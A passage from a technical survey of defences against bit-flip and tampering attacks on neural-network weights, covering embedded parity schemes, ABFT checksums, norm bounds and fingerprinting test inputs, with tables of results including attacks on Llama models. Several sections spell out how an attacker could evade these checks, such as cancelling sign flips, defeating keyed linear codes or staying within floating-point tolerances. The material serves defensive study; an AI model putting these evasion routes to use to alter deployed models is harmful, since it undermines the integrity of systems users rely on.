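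Another approach stores check bits in place of weight bits that carry no information. In 8-bit two's complement, every weight between −64 and 63 starts with two equal bits, so 5 starts with 00 and −3 with 11. The device can keep a check bit in the second position and later restore the original by copying the sign bit. If seven of every eight neighbouring weights are in this range, they free seven bits. According to ORNL, a US national laboratory, that is enough for a code that repairs one flipped bit in each 64-bit word. A special training step makes the weights fit the pattern. The 2022 paper *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* describes a method that needs no extra training and reports full accuracy at error rates 15 times higher on average.

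Opportunistic parity (2021) and E3-CODE (2026) also store parity in the weights. Rahaman and colleagues compare them with their own method, SANAI, in a test where errors come in bursts. The table gives the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three error rates, and the average share of accuracy each method kept across eight network and dataset combinations.

| Method | No errors | 1.5% of bits | 3% | 6% | Average share kept at 6% |
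|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic parity | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 76.1% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 65.1% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 76.1% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 70.0% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H, a stronger version | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 94% |
| SANAI | 82.8% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 97% |

These error rates are extreme and are a concern mainly for memory running at very low voltage. If 6% of bits flipped independently, 39% of 8-bit weights would contain an error. All figures except SANAI's come from the E3-CODE paper, which shares two authors with the SANAI paper and used less accurate networks. On ResNet-50, E3-CODE-H preserved a slightly larger share of the network's accuracy than SANAI did (98% against 97%). SANAI's lead in the average comes mostly from two compact networks on ImageNet.

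### LIMA's marks in the sum

In *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, Hosseini, Liu and colleagues store the check in the sum of each group of weights. Before the device ships, the developers change some weights by 1 until the top two bits of each group's 8-bit sum equal the bottom two. The bottom two bits then serve as the reference value for the top two, so LIMA doesn't need the protected storage that RADAR uses.

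In the RADAR example, the group 5, −12, 20 and 3 adds up to 16 (00010000), which already fits the rule. If the last weight were 4, the sum would be 17 (00010001), and the developers would lower one weight by 1.

| Change | 8-bit sum | Top two bits | Bottom two bits | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00010000 | 00 | 00 | – |
| One sign bit: 5 becomes −123 | 10010000 | 10 | 00 | Yes |
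| The next bit down: 5 becomes 69 | 01010000 | 01 | 00 | Yes |
| Two sign bits, same direction: 5 becomes −123, 20 becomes −108 | 00010000 | 00 | 00 | No |
| Two sign bits, opposite directions: 5 becomes −123, −12 becomes 116 | 00010000 | 00 | 00 | No |
| A sign bit and a matching low bit: 5 becomes −123, 20 becomes 22 | 10010010 | 10 | 10 | No |

Unlike RADAR's two-bit signature, LIMA detects the change from 5 to 69 but misses the two flips in the same direction, because an 8-bit sum loses the carry. LIMA also misses flips in the middle bits unless a carry reaches the top of the sum.

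The developers had to change 11% of the weights in ResNet-18 when they used groups of 7 to 9 weights, but only 0.7% with groups of 128 to 147. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points on three networks. Between two normal inputs, the device runs the check by feeding each layer an input of ones and zeros, so that the layer's ordinary multiply-and-add steps produce the group sums.

Hosseini and colleagues ran 20 standard attacks for each network and group size. LIMA detected every attack, though it caught only 70.5% to 99.5% of the individual bit flips. They then told the attacker exactly how the weights were grouped. When Rowhammer could flip only one chosen bit per memory page, none of the three evasion methods they tried reduced ResNet-18 to random guessing, even with 1,200 flips. With two flips per page and large groups, the attacker succeeded without raising an alarm, using about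 105 flips in matching high and low bits or about 252 in opposite pairs, compared with 14 on the unprotected network. Small groups stopped both kinds of evasion.

The groups are probably easier to discover than Hosseini and colleagues think, judging by their own numbers. Their scheme allows about 332,000 groupings for a layer of 36,864 weights in groups of nine. An attacker who knows the weights, as their tests assume, can try every grouping on another computer. The attacker can recognize the correct one because the top and bottom bits match in every group.

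In *Repair Brain Damage*, Jin and Xu (2026) build linear equations between real numbers into the weights. These equations can detect, locate and correct errors, including errors in the calculation, without adding parameters.

### DeepNcode's longer codes

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and uses extra memory. It replaces each weight with a longer code, chosen so that the changes attackers usually make require many bit flips. In a 4-bit network, one flip turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). DeepNcode stores these weights as 0101110 and 1010001, which differ in all seven bits. Any two codes differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips always produce an invalid pattern. The longer codes add 75% to the memory of a 4-bit network and at least 50% to that of an 8-bit one.

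Velčický and colleagues ran 7,500 attacks on unprotected networks and calculated how many bit flips the same weight changes would take under DeepNcode. In 8-bit networks, they would take 11.3 to 12.4 times as many on average. About 80% of the changes in those networks involved the sign bit, which DeepNcode protects most.

DeepNcode did not, however, test an attacker who looks for changes that need fewer bit flips. In the 7-bit code, turning −1 into 7 takes seven flips, but turning −1 into 6 takes only three and does nearly the same damage. An attacker who knows the codes would therefore need about three flips per weight, so the defender would gain much less. DeepNcode also assumes that nobody can tamper with the decoding program. To save time, it suggests decoding only once every 1,000 runs of the network. Between decodings, the processor presumably works from a decoded copy, which the code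 does not protect.

### How SANAI places its parity

SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, stays within the original memory and can repair many flips in one group. It concentrates this protection on the weights where flips do the most harm. The preparation has four steps:

1. **Find the fragile layers.** The developers flip a random 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. They protect the most fragile layers first, up to a chosen share of the weights, usually 10% to 40%. In the networks tested, the fragile layers were few and held few weights.
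2. **Code only the top bits.** A code computes parity from the top three or four bits of each protected weight, usually in groups of 12 to 24 weights. A group's top bits and their parity form a codeword.
3. **Hide the parity elsewhere.** The parity goes into the low bits of the robust layers, called carriers. In the simplest version, the device XORs each parity bit with a secret bit derived from a key and writes the result into the lowest bit of a carrier weight. If both bits are 1, the result is 0, and a carrier weight of 5 becomes 4. The main experiments hide five bits in each carrier weight.
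4. **Scatter the weights.** A secret permutation, also derived from the key, decides which weights of a layer share a codeword, so neighbouring weights usually end up in different ones.

When the device loads the model, it uses the key to recover the parity and regroup the weights. It then repairs the top bits.

### Why a codeword survives only *t* errors

In a code that repairs *t* errors, any two valid codewords differ in at least 2*t* + 1 bits. The decoder looks for the valid codeword closest to the bits it has read. For example, if 000 stands for 0 and 111 for 1, *t* is 1. If one bit of 000 flips to give 001, the closest codeword is still 000, and the decoder repairs the error. If two bits flip to give 011, the closest codeword is 111, and the decoder returns the wrong value. In longer codes, a decoder can also detect that no valid codeword is close enough and give up. In either case,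 the decoder can't recover the original once there are more than *t* errors.

SANAI uses two main codes. The light code adds 32 parity bits to 96 data bits and repairs up to four errors. The strong code adds 88 parity bits to 48 data bits and repairs up to 12. If 12% of the data bits flip at random and the parity bits are intact, a strong codeword has about six errors on average and more than 12 in only about one in 300 cases. But an attacker can aim many flips at one codeword, so SANAI scatters the weights.

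### The 500-flip test

Rahaman and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with 500 bit flips chosen by the standard gradient-based search. They applied the light code to 10% of the weights and compared two ways of grouping under the same flips.

| | Neighbouring weights share a codeword | Secret permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Codewords with more than four errors | 22 | 0 |
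| Most errors in one codeword | 14 | 3 |
| Accuracy after repair | 10.1% | 94.9% |

Without an attack, the network scores 95.1%, so the permutation alone made the difference between guessing and almost full accuracy.

The same method failed on the ImageNet version of ResNet-18. The decoder repaired every codeword, none of which had more than two errors, but accuracy stayed at 1.5%. The code protected only 10% of the weights, and the flips in the other 90% were enough to ruin the network. With 100 flips, accuracy was still 75.4%, close to the normal 76.1%, and with 250 flips it was 50.6%. Rahaman and colleagues write that protecting more of the weights would solve this, but they don't report testing the attack on this network with more protection.

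Compact networks, the kind most likely to run on a small device, also did badly. On CIFAR-10, even with the strong code, accuracy was 64.1% for MobileNetV2 and 10.3% for EfficientNet-B0, although EfficientNet-B0 had no overloaded codeword. These attackers weren't trying to avoid the protected layers. An attacker who did could exploit the unprotected layers, the same weakness that HASHTAG has in its unhashed layers.

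### Language models

For language models, SANAI puts 12 weights in each codeword and uses the strong code, which can repair 12 errors. An attack that flips only sign bits changes at most one bit per weight, so as long as the parity is intact, the code can repair every codeword in a protected layer, however many sign bits the attack flips.

In an 8-bit Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, ten bit flips chosen by AttentionBreaker's method lowered the MMLU score from 71.0% to 27.0%. SANAI restored the score exactly, even after 1.17 million sign-bit flips by an attacker who took the repair into account. SilentStriker's 160 flips lowered the score from 70.0% to 37.0%, and SANAI again restored it, this time with 60% of the weights protected.

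The share of weights protected mattered here too. At 10% or 20%, the protected set did not include the layer that AttentionBreaker targeted, and the score stayed at 27.0%. At 30%, it did, and the score recovered fully. The method of ranking layers mattered just as much. On the smaller Qwen2-0.5B, ranking layers by the size of their weights left the attacked layer unprotected, while a ranking that also used gradients included it.

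Random errors gave mixed results. With 6% of bits flipped, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 7.95 in Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights but rose from 42.9 to 61.1 in the much smaller GPT-2. At 8%, GPT-2's perplexity reached about 1,900. These tests left out the tables that convert words to numbers and back, which SANAI did not protect in its main experiments.

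### An attacker who holds the key

To overload a codeword of 12 weights, an attacker has to flip more than one bit in at least one weight. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B by placing 13 errors in each targeted codeword. The table shows the model's perplexity after repair. Without an attack, its perplexity is 17.65.

| Errors | Neighbouring weights, public layout | Secret permutation, no key | Secret permutation, attacker has the key |
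|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without the key, the errors scattered and the decoder repaired them all. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that an attacker with the key can break codewords again but does less damage per error than against the public layout. Their figures support this at 650 errors, but at 1,300 the attacker with the key did more damage. On Llama-3.2-1B, this happened from 260 errors upwards. Defenders therefore can't rely on the permutation once an attacker knows the key. An attacker who has the key and can write to memory freely wouldn't need to overload the decoder, because they could compute valid parity for any weights they chose.

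### Clean carriers and the 48% ceiling

SANAI's main tests with random errors assume that the carrier layers stay clean. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 12% error rate in the protected layers amounts to only 2.3% of the model's bits. Rahaman and colleagues consider this realistic for low-voltage memory and Rowhammer. But a device that runs its whole weight memory at low voltage would have errors in the carriers too.

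Another test put errors in every layer. At a 12% error rate, ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy with scattered parity, 78.8% with parity in its original order, and 10.8% with no protection. The protected results are better than the survival rule predicts. When the parity is also exposed to errors, a 136-bit codeword has about 16 errors on average, more than the 12 the code can repair. Scattering doesn't lower that average, so the paper's explanation that scattering keeps the parity within the repair limit doesn't account for the result.

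The space in the carrier weights also limits how much of a model SANAI can protect. With three coded bits per weight, the strong code needs 5.5 parity bits for each protected weight, and each carrier weight holds five, so SANAI can protect at most about 48% of the weights. The same calculation gives a limit of 41% with four coded bits.

Above the ceiling, SANAI stores the remaining parity in the protected layers, where errors can reach it. In a test where some of the parity was stored this way, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at a 6% error rate. The scheme does not work on networks with 4-bit weights because they have too few spare bits. *UniCASE* (2026) argues more broadly that embedded parity can correct only a limited number of errors and may protect less than conventional ECC.

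Detecting tampering takes much less space than repairing the damage. The hidden checks in SILK, from the previous section, take up under 2% of the data, even with 4-bit weights.

### Wrong repairs

Rahaman and colleagues' checking circuit stores 14 parity bits in the lowest bits of each block of 16 neighbouring weights. It adds about 0.4% to the accelerator's area. Any two valid blocks differ in at least five bits, so the circuit detects up to four flips in a block. In a test that covered every bit position, it detected all 70,192 single flips. A second design, based on a weighted sum, missed every sign-bit flip because the resulting change of 128 moved the sum by exactly two periods of its pattern.

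The same 14 parity bits could repair two flips instead of detecting four. But three flips could then lead to a wrong repair, as in the GPU memory with ECC described earlier. When Rahaman and colleagues tested circuits that repair blocks as they arrive, 44% to 47% of blocks with more errors than the code could repair came out wrong without warning. Repairing blocks in the circuit would also have required a buffer as large as the whole weight file. They therefore used the circuit only to raise an alarm and left the repair to software. A software decoder using the light code was much safer. With five errors, one more than it can repair, it gave a wrong result in 3.1% of cases and raised an alarm in the rest.

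Decoding with the wrong key can cause wrong repairs even if no bit has flipped. It reduced the accuracy of an undamaged ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 76.1% to 67.3%.

### No cryptographic guarantee

The checking circuit XORs its parity with a secret stream of bits, but an attacker can choose flips that pass the check without knowing the secret. The code is linear, so the secret cancels out, as a secret starting number does in a CRC. This contradicts the paper's claim that the secret prevents an attacker from changing the weights and rewriting the parity to match. The attack takes at least five flips in one block, which is difficult with Rowhammer but easy for software that can write to the memory. The software version is harder to attack this way because the permutation hides which weights belong together.

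Rahaman and colleagues describe SANAI's keyed repair as fault tolerance with "lightweight access control" and state that they do not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

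## Can a layer's output be checked instead of its weights?

Yes, algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) compares the sum of a layer's outputs with a second calculation that should give the same result. This also catches arithmetic errors, which a checksum on the weights misses. But it catches altered weights only if the second calculation uses sums taken from the approved model.

### How ABFT works

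Huang and Abraham published ABFT in 1984 as a check on matrix multiplication, the main step in most layers. Such a layer multiplies its inputs *X* by a table of weights *W* to get its outputs *Y* = *XW*. Each column of *W* produces one output, and each row holds the weights that multiply one input, which is the reverse of the layout in the first section.

The device adds up each row of *W*. Multiplying the inputs by these row sums must give the sum of the outputs, because both routes add up the same products in a different order. For example, let *X* = [1, 2] and *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]:

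- The outputs are 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, which add up to 17.
- The row sums are 3 and 7, and 1 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 17.

If a faulty circuit gives 14 for the second output instead of 10, the outputs add up to 21 and no longer match.

A second set of sums can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes the usual method, which multiplies each output by its position before adding. The correct weighted sum is 1 × 7 + 2 × 10 = 27, and the faulty one is 1 × 7 + 2 × 14 = 35. The plain sum is off by 4 and the weighted sum by 8. Since 8/4 = 2, the second output is wrong, and subtracting 4 from it corrects the error. This works only if a single output in the row is wrong.

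### Stored and recomputed sums

Now suppose a sign-bit flip changes the weight 4 to −124. The outputs become 7 and −246, which add up to −239.

| Row sums used in the check | Expected sum | Actual sum | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from the approved model: 3 and 7 | 17 | −239 | Yes |
| Recomputed from the altered weights: 3 and −121 | −239 | −239 | No |

If the device recomputes the row sums from its current weights, the check confirms only that it multiplied correctly by those weights, whatever they are. To detect tampering, the device must use row sums taken from the approved model and keep them inside the trust boundary, like any other reference value.

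Some versions of ABFT add up a batch of inputs instead of the weights. Both calculations in the check then use the same altered weights, so these versions miss the change too. Partly for this reason, Li, Huang and colleagues at Facebook summed the weights in *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021). They were concerned with accidental errors, which are more likely to hit the weights because weights stay in memory much longer than inputs.

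Storing the sums also saves time. For *m* inputs processed together and a table of *k* rows and *n* columns, recomputing the row sums increases the number of operations by a fraction 1/(2*m*), and the rest of the check increases it by 1/*n* + 1/(2*k*). With one input and a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, these increases are 50% and 0.15%. In practice, the check takes longer than expected from these counts. Li and colleagues report an overhead below 20%.

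However, their program packs the row sums into the same blocks of memory as the weights. This is reasonable for detecting random errors, but an attacker who can change the weights could change the sums too.

### Exact checks on 8-bit layers

Integer multiplication and addition involve no rounding, so on an 8-bit network the two calculations match exactly unless something has gone wrong. The check therefore needs no tolerance and raises no false alarms on a healthy device.

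The comparison has to come before the device converts the layer's 32-bit results back to 8 bits, because the conversion rounds each result, and the sum of rounded numbers can differ from the rounded sum. For instance, 1.4 and 1.4 each round to 1, which gives a total of 2, but their sum, 2.8, rounds to 3. The check therefore doesn't cover the conversion, though Li and colleagues put it at only about 2% to 5% of the running time. If the device adds the biases after the comparison, the check also misses changes to them, including those made in Abumandour and colleagues' attack.

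The row sums of 8-bit weights don't fit into 8 bits, and calculating with 32-bit sums is slower, so the Facebook program keeps only each sum's remainder after division by 127. A single bit flip changes a number by a power of 2, which is never a multiple of 127, so any single flip in the 32-bit results changes the remainder.

A flipped weight is less certain to be detected, because the device first multiplies the change by an input. With 8-bit inputs from 0 to 255, the check misses the flip if the input is 0, 127 or 254. If all inputs are equally likely, it detects 98.8% of single flips with one input and more with several. Many layers turn negative results into zero, so real inputs are often zero and the rate for one input would be lower. When the input is zero, the check misses the altered weight, but the weight doesn't affect that output either.

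An attacker can exploit a check that compares only remainders after division by 127. Flipping the sign bit and the lowest bit of the weight 4 gives −123, a change of −127. In the example, the outputs then add up to −237, which differs from 17 by twice 127, so the remainders match. These two flips would therefore pass the check for every input, although comparing the full 32-bit sums would detect them.

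Like any plain sum, full row sums still miss two opposite sign-bit flips in the same row, whatever the input. The position-weighted sums would catch such a pair but, like Fletcher's checksum, would miss larger sets of flips that cancel in both sums.

### Why floating-point layers need a tolerance

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of its terms. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the scale of the number and seven mantissa bits that set its digits. This format can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because the result is rounded down each time, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

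ABFT's two routes add in different orders, so their results usually differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The device therefore has to ignore differences below some tolerance. A tolerance that is too small causes false alarms, and one that is too large lets real errors pass.

The traditional tolerance is based on *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each output and *u* is the relative rounding error of the format. The formula behind it requires *Ku* to be at most 0.01. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) calculate that for 4,096 products, *Ku* is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers, which is within this limit, but about 32 with bfloat16. When they tried the check in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

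Gao and colleagues instead estimate the tolerance from the largest, smallest and average values in each row. In bfloat16, their tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. It caused no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. The check detected every flip in the top four exponent bits, where a flip changes a number by a factor of at least 65,536. It detected at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, where a flip only doubles or halves the number.

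Much of the rounding happens at the end, when the processor shortens a 32-bit result to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues found that comparing the sums before this step allows a tolerance about 1,000 times finer. This comparison requires developers to build the check into the multiplication program, because the 32-bit results are not available afterwards.

### Khosla's calibrated threshold

Khosla (2026) measured the rounding differences directly in *Calibrating the Checksum*. A graphics card multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 bfloat16 matrices, which gave about 80 million fault-free row differences. Khosla fitted a statistical curve to the largest 1% and extended it to find the threshold that healthy hardware would exceed in one multiplication per million. Even this rate can produce many false alarms over hours of operation.

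The threshold is about 3.14 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, relative to the total size of the products used to compute a row. Khosla then flipped single bits in the results.

| Bit flipped | Flips detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Top four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

The check also missed flips of two or four of the lowest mantissa bits at once, detecting none of 600 such cases in total. It fell short of the 90% detection target for exponent flips that Khosla had set before collecting any data.

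These rates cover only bit flips in the finished output, not in the weights, inputs or intermediate results. Khosla measured them on one model of graphics card and states that they don't estimate how often real hardware fails.

The two bfloat16 studies found different effects of layer size. Khosla found that detection of sign flips stayed near 77% as *K* rose from 512 to 8,192. In Gao and colleagues' tests, detection of flips in one of the lower exponent bits fell from 73% to 40% as *K* rose from 1,024 to 4,096. The results probably differ because Khosla measured a new tolerance for each size, while Gao and colleagues used a formula that overestimates rounding error more as matrices grow.

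Khosla also describes a programming error that other developers could easily repeat. A flipped exponent bit can produce an infinite or invalid result, and an invalid number never tests as greater than a threshold. Khosla's first analysis therefore counted some of the largest errors as undetected, up to 14 in 100 in one test. A correct check raises an alarm for any infinite or invalid result.

### Real faults in data centres

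Most studies of silent data corruption simulate the faults, but Ma and colleagues used 15 faulty server nodes from a cloud provider. The nodes had failed the provider's tests because they produced wrong results without an error signal. The researchers trained language models on each faulty node alongside a healthy one and compared the results. They also cite Meta's report that such faults interrupted Llama 3's training six times in 54 days.

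They then added ABFT to all the linear layers, using 32-bit numbers so that the traditional tolerance would be valid. The check raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 nodes and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- **The errors were too small.** On one node, about 0.5% of the outputs in one type of layer were wrong, some by a factor of more than 1,000. Even so, they estimate that this would change a row sum by a factor of only about five, which is probably within the tolerance.
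- **The check slowed the machine down.** Some of the faults appear mainly under heavy load, and the extra steps reduced the load.
- **The errors occurred elsewhere.** ABFT checks only the matrix multiplications.

The result therefore does not mean that ABFT detects one fault in 15. Ma and colleagues report the alarms but not how many errors occurred in the same run, and three of the nodes had shown no errors in an earlier test of individual layers. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) favour the third explanation in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect such errors reliably. *TrainSDC* lists duplicate execution among the existing defences, along with monitoring overall training signals and testing for faulty devices.

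Many of the errors that ABFT misses may do little damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao flipped bits in the inputs of multiplication instructions while training a small language model for 1,000 steps. Only flips in the exponent bits noticeably affected its error on test data. But small errors can still change the weights. On Ma and colleagues' faulty nodes, the models' weights drifted from those on the healthy node even though training error looked the same. On one faulty node, a late disturbance during further training reduced accuracy to zero on two of six question sets.

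If an error during training corrupts a model's weights and developers approve the model, they compute the reference values from the corrupted weights, so later integrity checks won't detect the error.

### Checks on attention layers

Language models also contain attention layers, which combine information from different words. An attention layer compares each word's query vector with the key vectors of other words to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average the words' value vectors. Softmax isn't linear, so ordinary ABFT has to check the multiplications before and after it separately.

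*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses a single check for the whole attention layer. Its circuit appends the sum of each value vector's elements to that vector and averages it along with the other elements. Suppose two words have the value vectors [4, 8] and [2, 6], with sums of 12 and 8, and attention shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The output is [2.5, 6.5], which adds up to 9. Averaging the sums gives the same number, 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8 = 9.

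They designed the circuit for a 28-nanometre process and simulated it. The check added about 4.6% to the accelerator's area and 1.5% to its power on average. In 10,000 simulated runs for each of four models, with one random bit flip per run, the check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of the faults. Another 0.6% to 2.7% were false alarms because the flip hit the checking circuit, and the check missed up to 0.5%.

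These rates are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which uses the same scores in both calculations. If a fault changes the shares in the example to 0.5 each, the output becomes [3, 7], which adds up to 10. The averaged sums also give 10, so the check passes. The tests included flips in stored query vectors, which would change the scores in this way.

The check also doesn't detect altered weights. Earlier layers compute the queries, keys and values, and Titopoulos and colleagues assume that a separate check protects the memory that holds them. If someone has changed an earlier layer's weights, the attention layer receives wrong inputs but processes them correctly, so the check passes.

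### Checking only some layers

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models to find the layers where an error does the most harm. They found that layers with fewer outputs than inputs tend to amplify an error, while layers with more outputs tend to dilute it. They therefore propose ABFT only for layers whose output is no larger than their input.

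This covered about 31% of the multiplication work and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from the injected faults. Huang and colleagues estimated the saving by counting operations and did not measure running time.

Their version adds up the inputs rather than the weights, so it would miss altered weights even in the protected layers. Another of their proposals, which has the model generate the first piece of its answer twice and compares the two, would also miss them, because a model with altered weights would give the same wrong answer both times. This check detected 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first piece by only 3.4%. Skipping layers also creates the same weakness as in HASHTAG, since an attacker can work out from the layer sizes which ones the device checks.

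### Norm bounds

A test that takes less computation checks only whether an output is too large to be possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an output can't exceed the length of the input vector times the length of the weight column (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). In the example, the input [1, 2] has a length of √5 and the second column, [2, 4], has a length of √20. The limit is therefore √100 = 10, and the output is exactly 10.

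As with ABFT, the device has to take the lengths from the approved model to detect altered weights. When the weight of 4 changes to −124, the output becomes −246, far outside the stored limit of 10. If the device recomputed the length from the altered column, the limit would rise to about 277 and the output would pass.

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, compared this test with Gao and colleagues' version of ABFT. They flipped between 1 and 256 bits in layer outputs while four language models with seven or eight billion weights answered questions. The norm test had 99% of ABFT's detection ability on average, and neither method raised a false alarm. ABFT slowed the models by about 6% to 13%, and the norm test by less than 5%.

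The norm test did much worse on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the component that chooses which parts of the network process each word. It kept only 55% of ABFT's detection ability there. A small error can change the router's choice without making any output unusually large.

Both methods also missed small errors that later changed the text. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier words in a cache and reuses them for every new word, so one undetected error can affect the rest of the answer. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned off the cache, fewer undetected faults changed the text.

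The 99% figure applies to flipped outputs in bfloat16, where a single flip can make a number enormous. The norm test would almost never detect a single altered 8-bit weight. Suppose a column has 4,096 weights with magnitudes of about 30, and the inputs are all similar in magnitude. The limit is then about 123,000 times the magnitude of one input, while flipping a weight's sign bit changes the output by only 128 times that magnitude.

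### Deliberate changes within the tolerance

The tests in this section covered only accidental faults, real or simulated, and none included an attacker who chooses changes that will pass the check. In floating point, such changes seem easy to find, even if the device stores its sums safely.

In Khosla's tests, the inputs and weights lie between −1 and 1, and the total size of the products behind each row is about 4.2 million. Multiplying this by the threshold gives a tolerance of about 13 for the sum of a row's outputs. Changing one weight from 1 to −1 shifts that sum by at most 2, so the check would almost always miss it. An attacker could change several weights this way, and could choose increases and decreases in the same row of *W* that cancel, as in the 8-bit case.

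A typical single output in those tests has a magnitude of about 21, so an attacker could change one by more than half without raising an alarm. Comparing the sums before the final rounding would help. If this reduced Khosla's tolerance by the factor of 1,000 that Gao and colleagues give, to about 0.013, the check would catch most changes to a single weight.

Attackers have fewer options on an 8-bit network with full, safely stored sums, because the check requires an exact match. To pass it for every input, they must keep every row sum of *W* unchanged. Applying RADAR's masking to the outputs would make this harder, provided the stored row sums use the same secret signs.

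## Can tampering be detected without reading the weights?

Yes, a changed weight can alter the network's answers or the chip's power use, and a trusted processor can detect it by repeating the calculation. These methods are useful when the user can't read the weights, as with a licensed model whose seller keeps them secret, or when the software that would read them may be compromised. But they detect a change only if it affects the calculation being observed, so they usually give a weaker guarantee than a hash of the weights.

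### Test inputs with known answers

The owner of a model can run the approved version on a few inputs, save the answers and later compare them with the deployed model's answers. Ordinary images work poorly for this, because small weight changes rarely alter the label and a backdoor changes the answer only when its trigger is present. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, by He, Zhang and Lee, therefore describes images designed so that the model's answers depend strongly on its weights.

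Sensitivity is the sum of the squares of each output's response to a small change in each weight. In a single row, the response to a weight is the input it multiplies. The row in the first section has the inputs 20, 10 and 4, so its sensitivity is 20² + 10² + 4² = 516. A program starts with an ordinary picture and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the sensitivity, while keeping the picture close to the original.

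One such sample can still fail to reveal a change. If a neuron (one row together with the function after it) outputs zero for that sample, small changes to its weights have no effect. He et al. therefore generate 500 samples and repeatedly pick the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. The table shows the share of altered models that went undetected when the device returned only its top label.

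| Change to the model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compressed model substituted | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

To miss at most one in 1,000 of the stop-sign attacks, a user would need 116 to 125 ordinary pictures but only two sensitive samples. The figures for compression are less certain because the paper is inconsistent. In this table, eight samples bring the miss rate below 0.1%, but elsewhere the paper gives 18 as the number needed to reach 0.1%.

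He and colleagues designed the samples to react to weights in the last layer because they argue that all existing attacks change that layer. But a bit-flip attack can leave the last layer unchanged. Galil and colleagues, for example, attacked ResNet-50 by flipping two sign bits in early layers. He and colleagues also guarantee zero false alarms, on the grounds that the same calculation always gives the same answer. That is reasonable for integer arithmetic, but in floating point, an untampered model could label a sample differently on another type of device if the sample's top two classes are nearly tied.

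A later test gave much weaker results. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, tried five methods of making test inputs on 270 altered image models, including models with flipped bits. The altered model gave a sensitive sample a different label in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary picture. The best method, which looks for pictures where several classes have almost equal scores, reached 49%. If each query independently had the same chance of revealing the change, detecting 95% of altered models would take 22 sensitive samples, 41 ordinary pictures or five samples from the best method. Lightly altered models would need more. All five methods lose their advantage over ordinary pictures if whoever runs the altered model can recognise the test inputs.

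### Comparing numbers instead of labels

The predicted label changes only when another class becomes more probable than the original top class, so most small errors don't affect it. When the face recogniser returned the probability of every class to two decimal places, a single sensitive sample detected every backdoored version.

PBEDC, a method tested on the image-and-text model CLIP, also compares probabilities. To choose the test pictures, developers flip random bits in a copy of the model, one at a time, and record which pictures' outputs change. In simulations, ten pictures chosen this way detected more than 95% of new single-bit flips. When the method relied on changed labels instead, the rate fell below 20%. The flips it missed changed no labels in the tests. Running the ten pictures once for every 10,000 ordinary ones adds only 0.1% to the computation. The simulations did not include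 an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

### Checking every answer with CheckNet

Test inputs reveal nothing about errors that occur between tests. Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung (2019), in *CheckNet*, check each real answer instead, for an owner who sends inputs to someone else's device. The method combines two checks:

- **HashCheck** tests whether the answer belongs to the input. A fixed random function turns the network's output into a 64-bit code, and a small second network learns to predict that code from the input alone. If the two codes differ in too many bits, the owner rejects the answer.
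- **CrossCheck** tests whether someone has edited the answer. The owner expands a ten-class network to 100 outputs and retrains the last layer so that 30 secret sets of ten outputs each give the classification independently. Someone who raises one output without knowing the sets will change some votes but not others.

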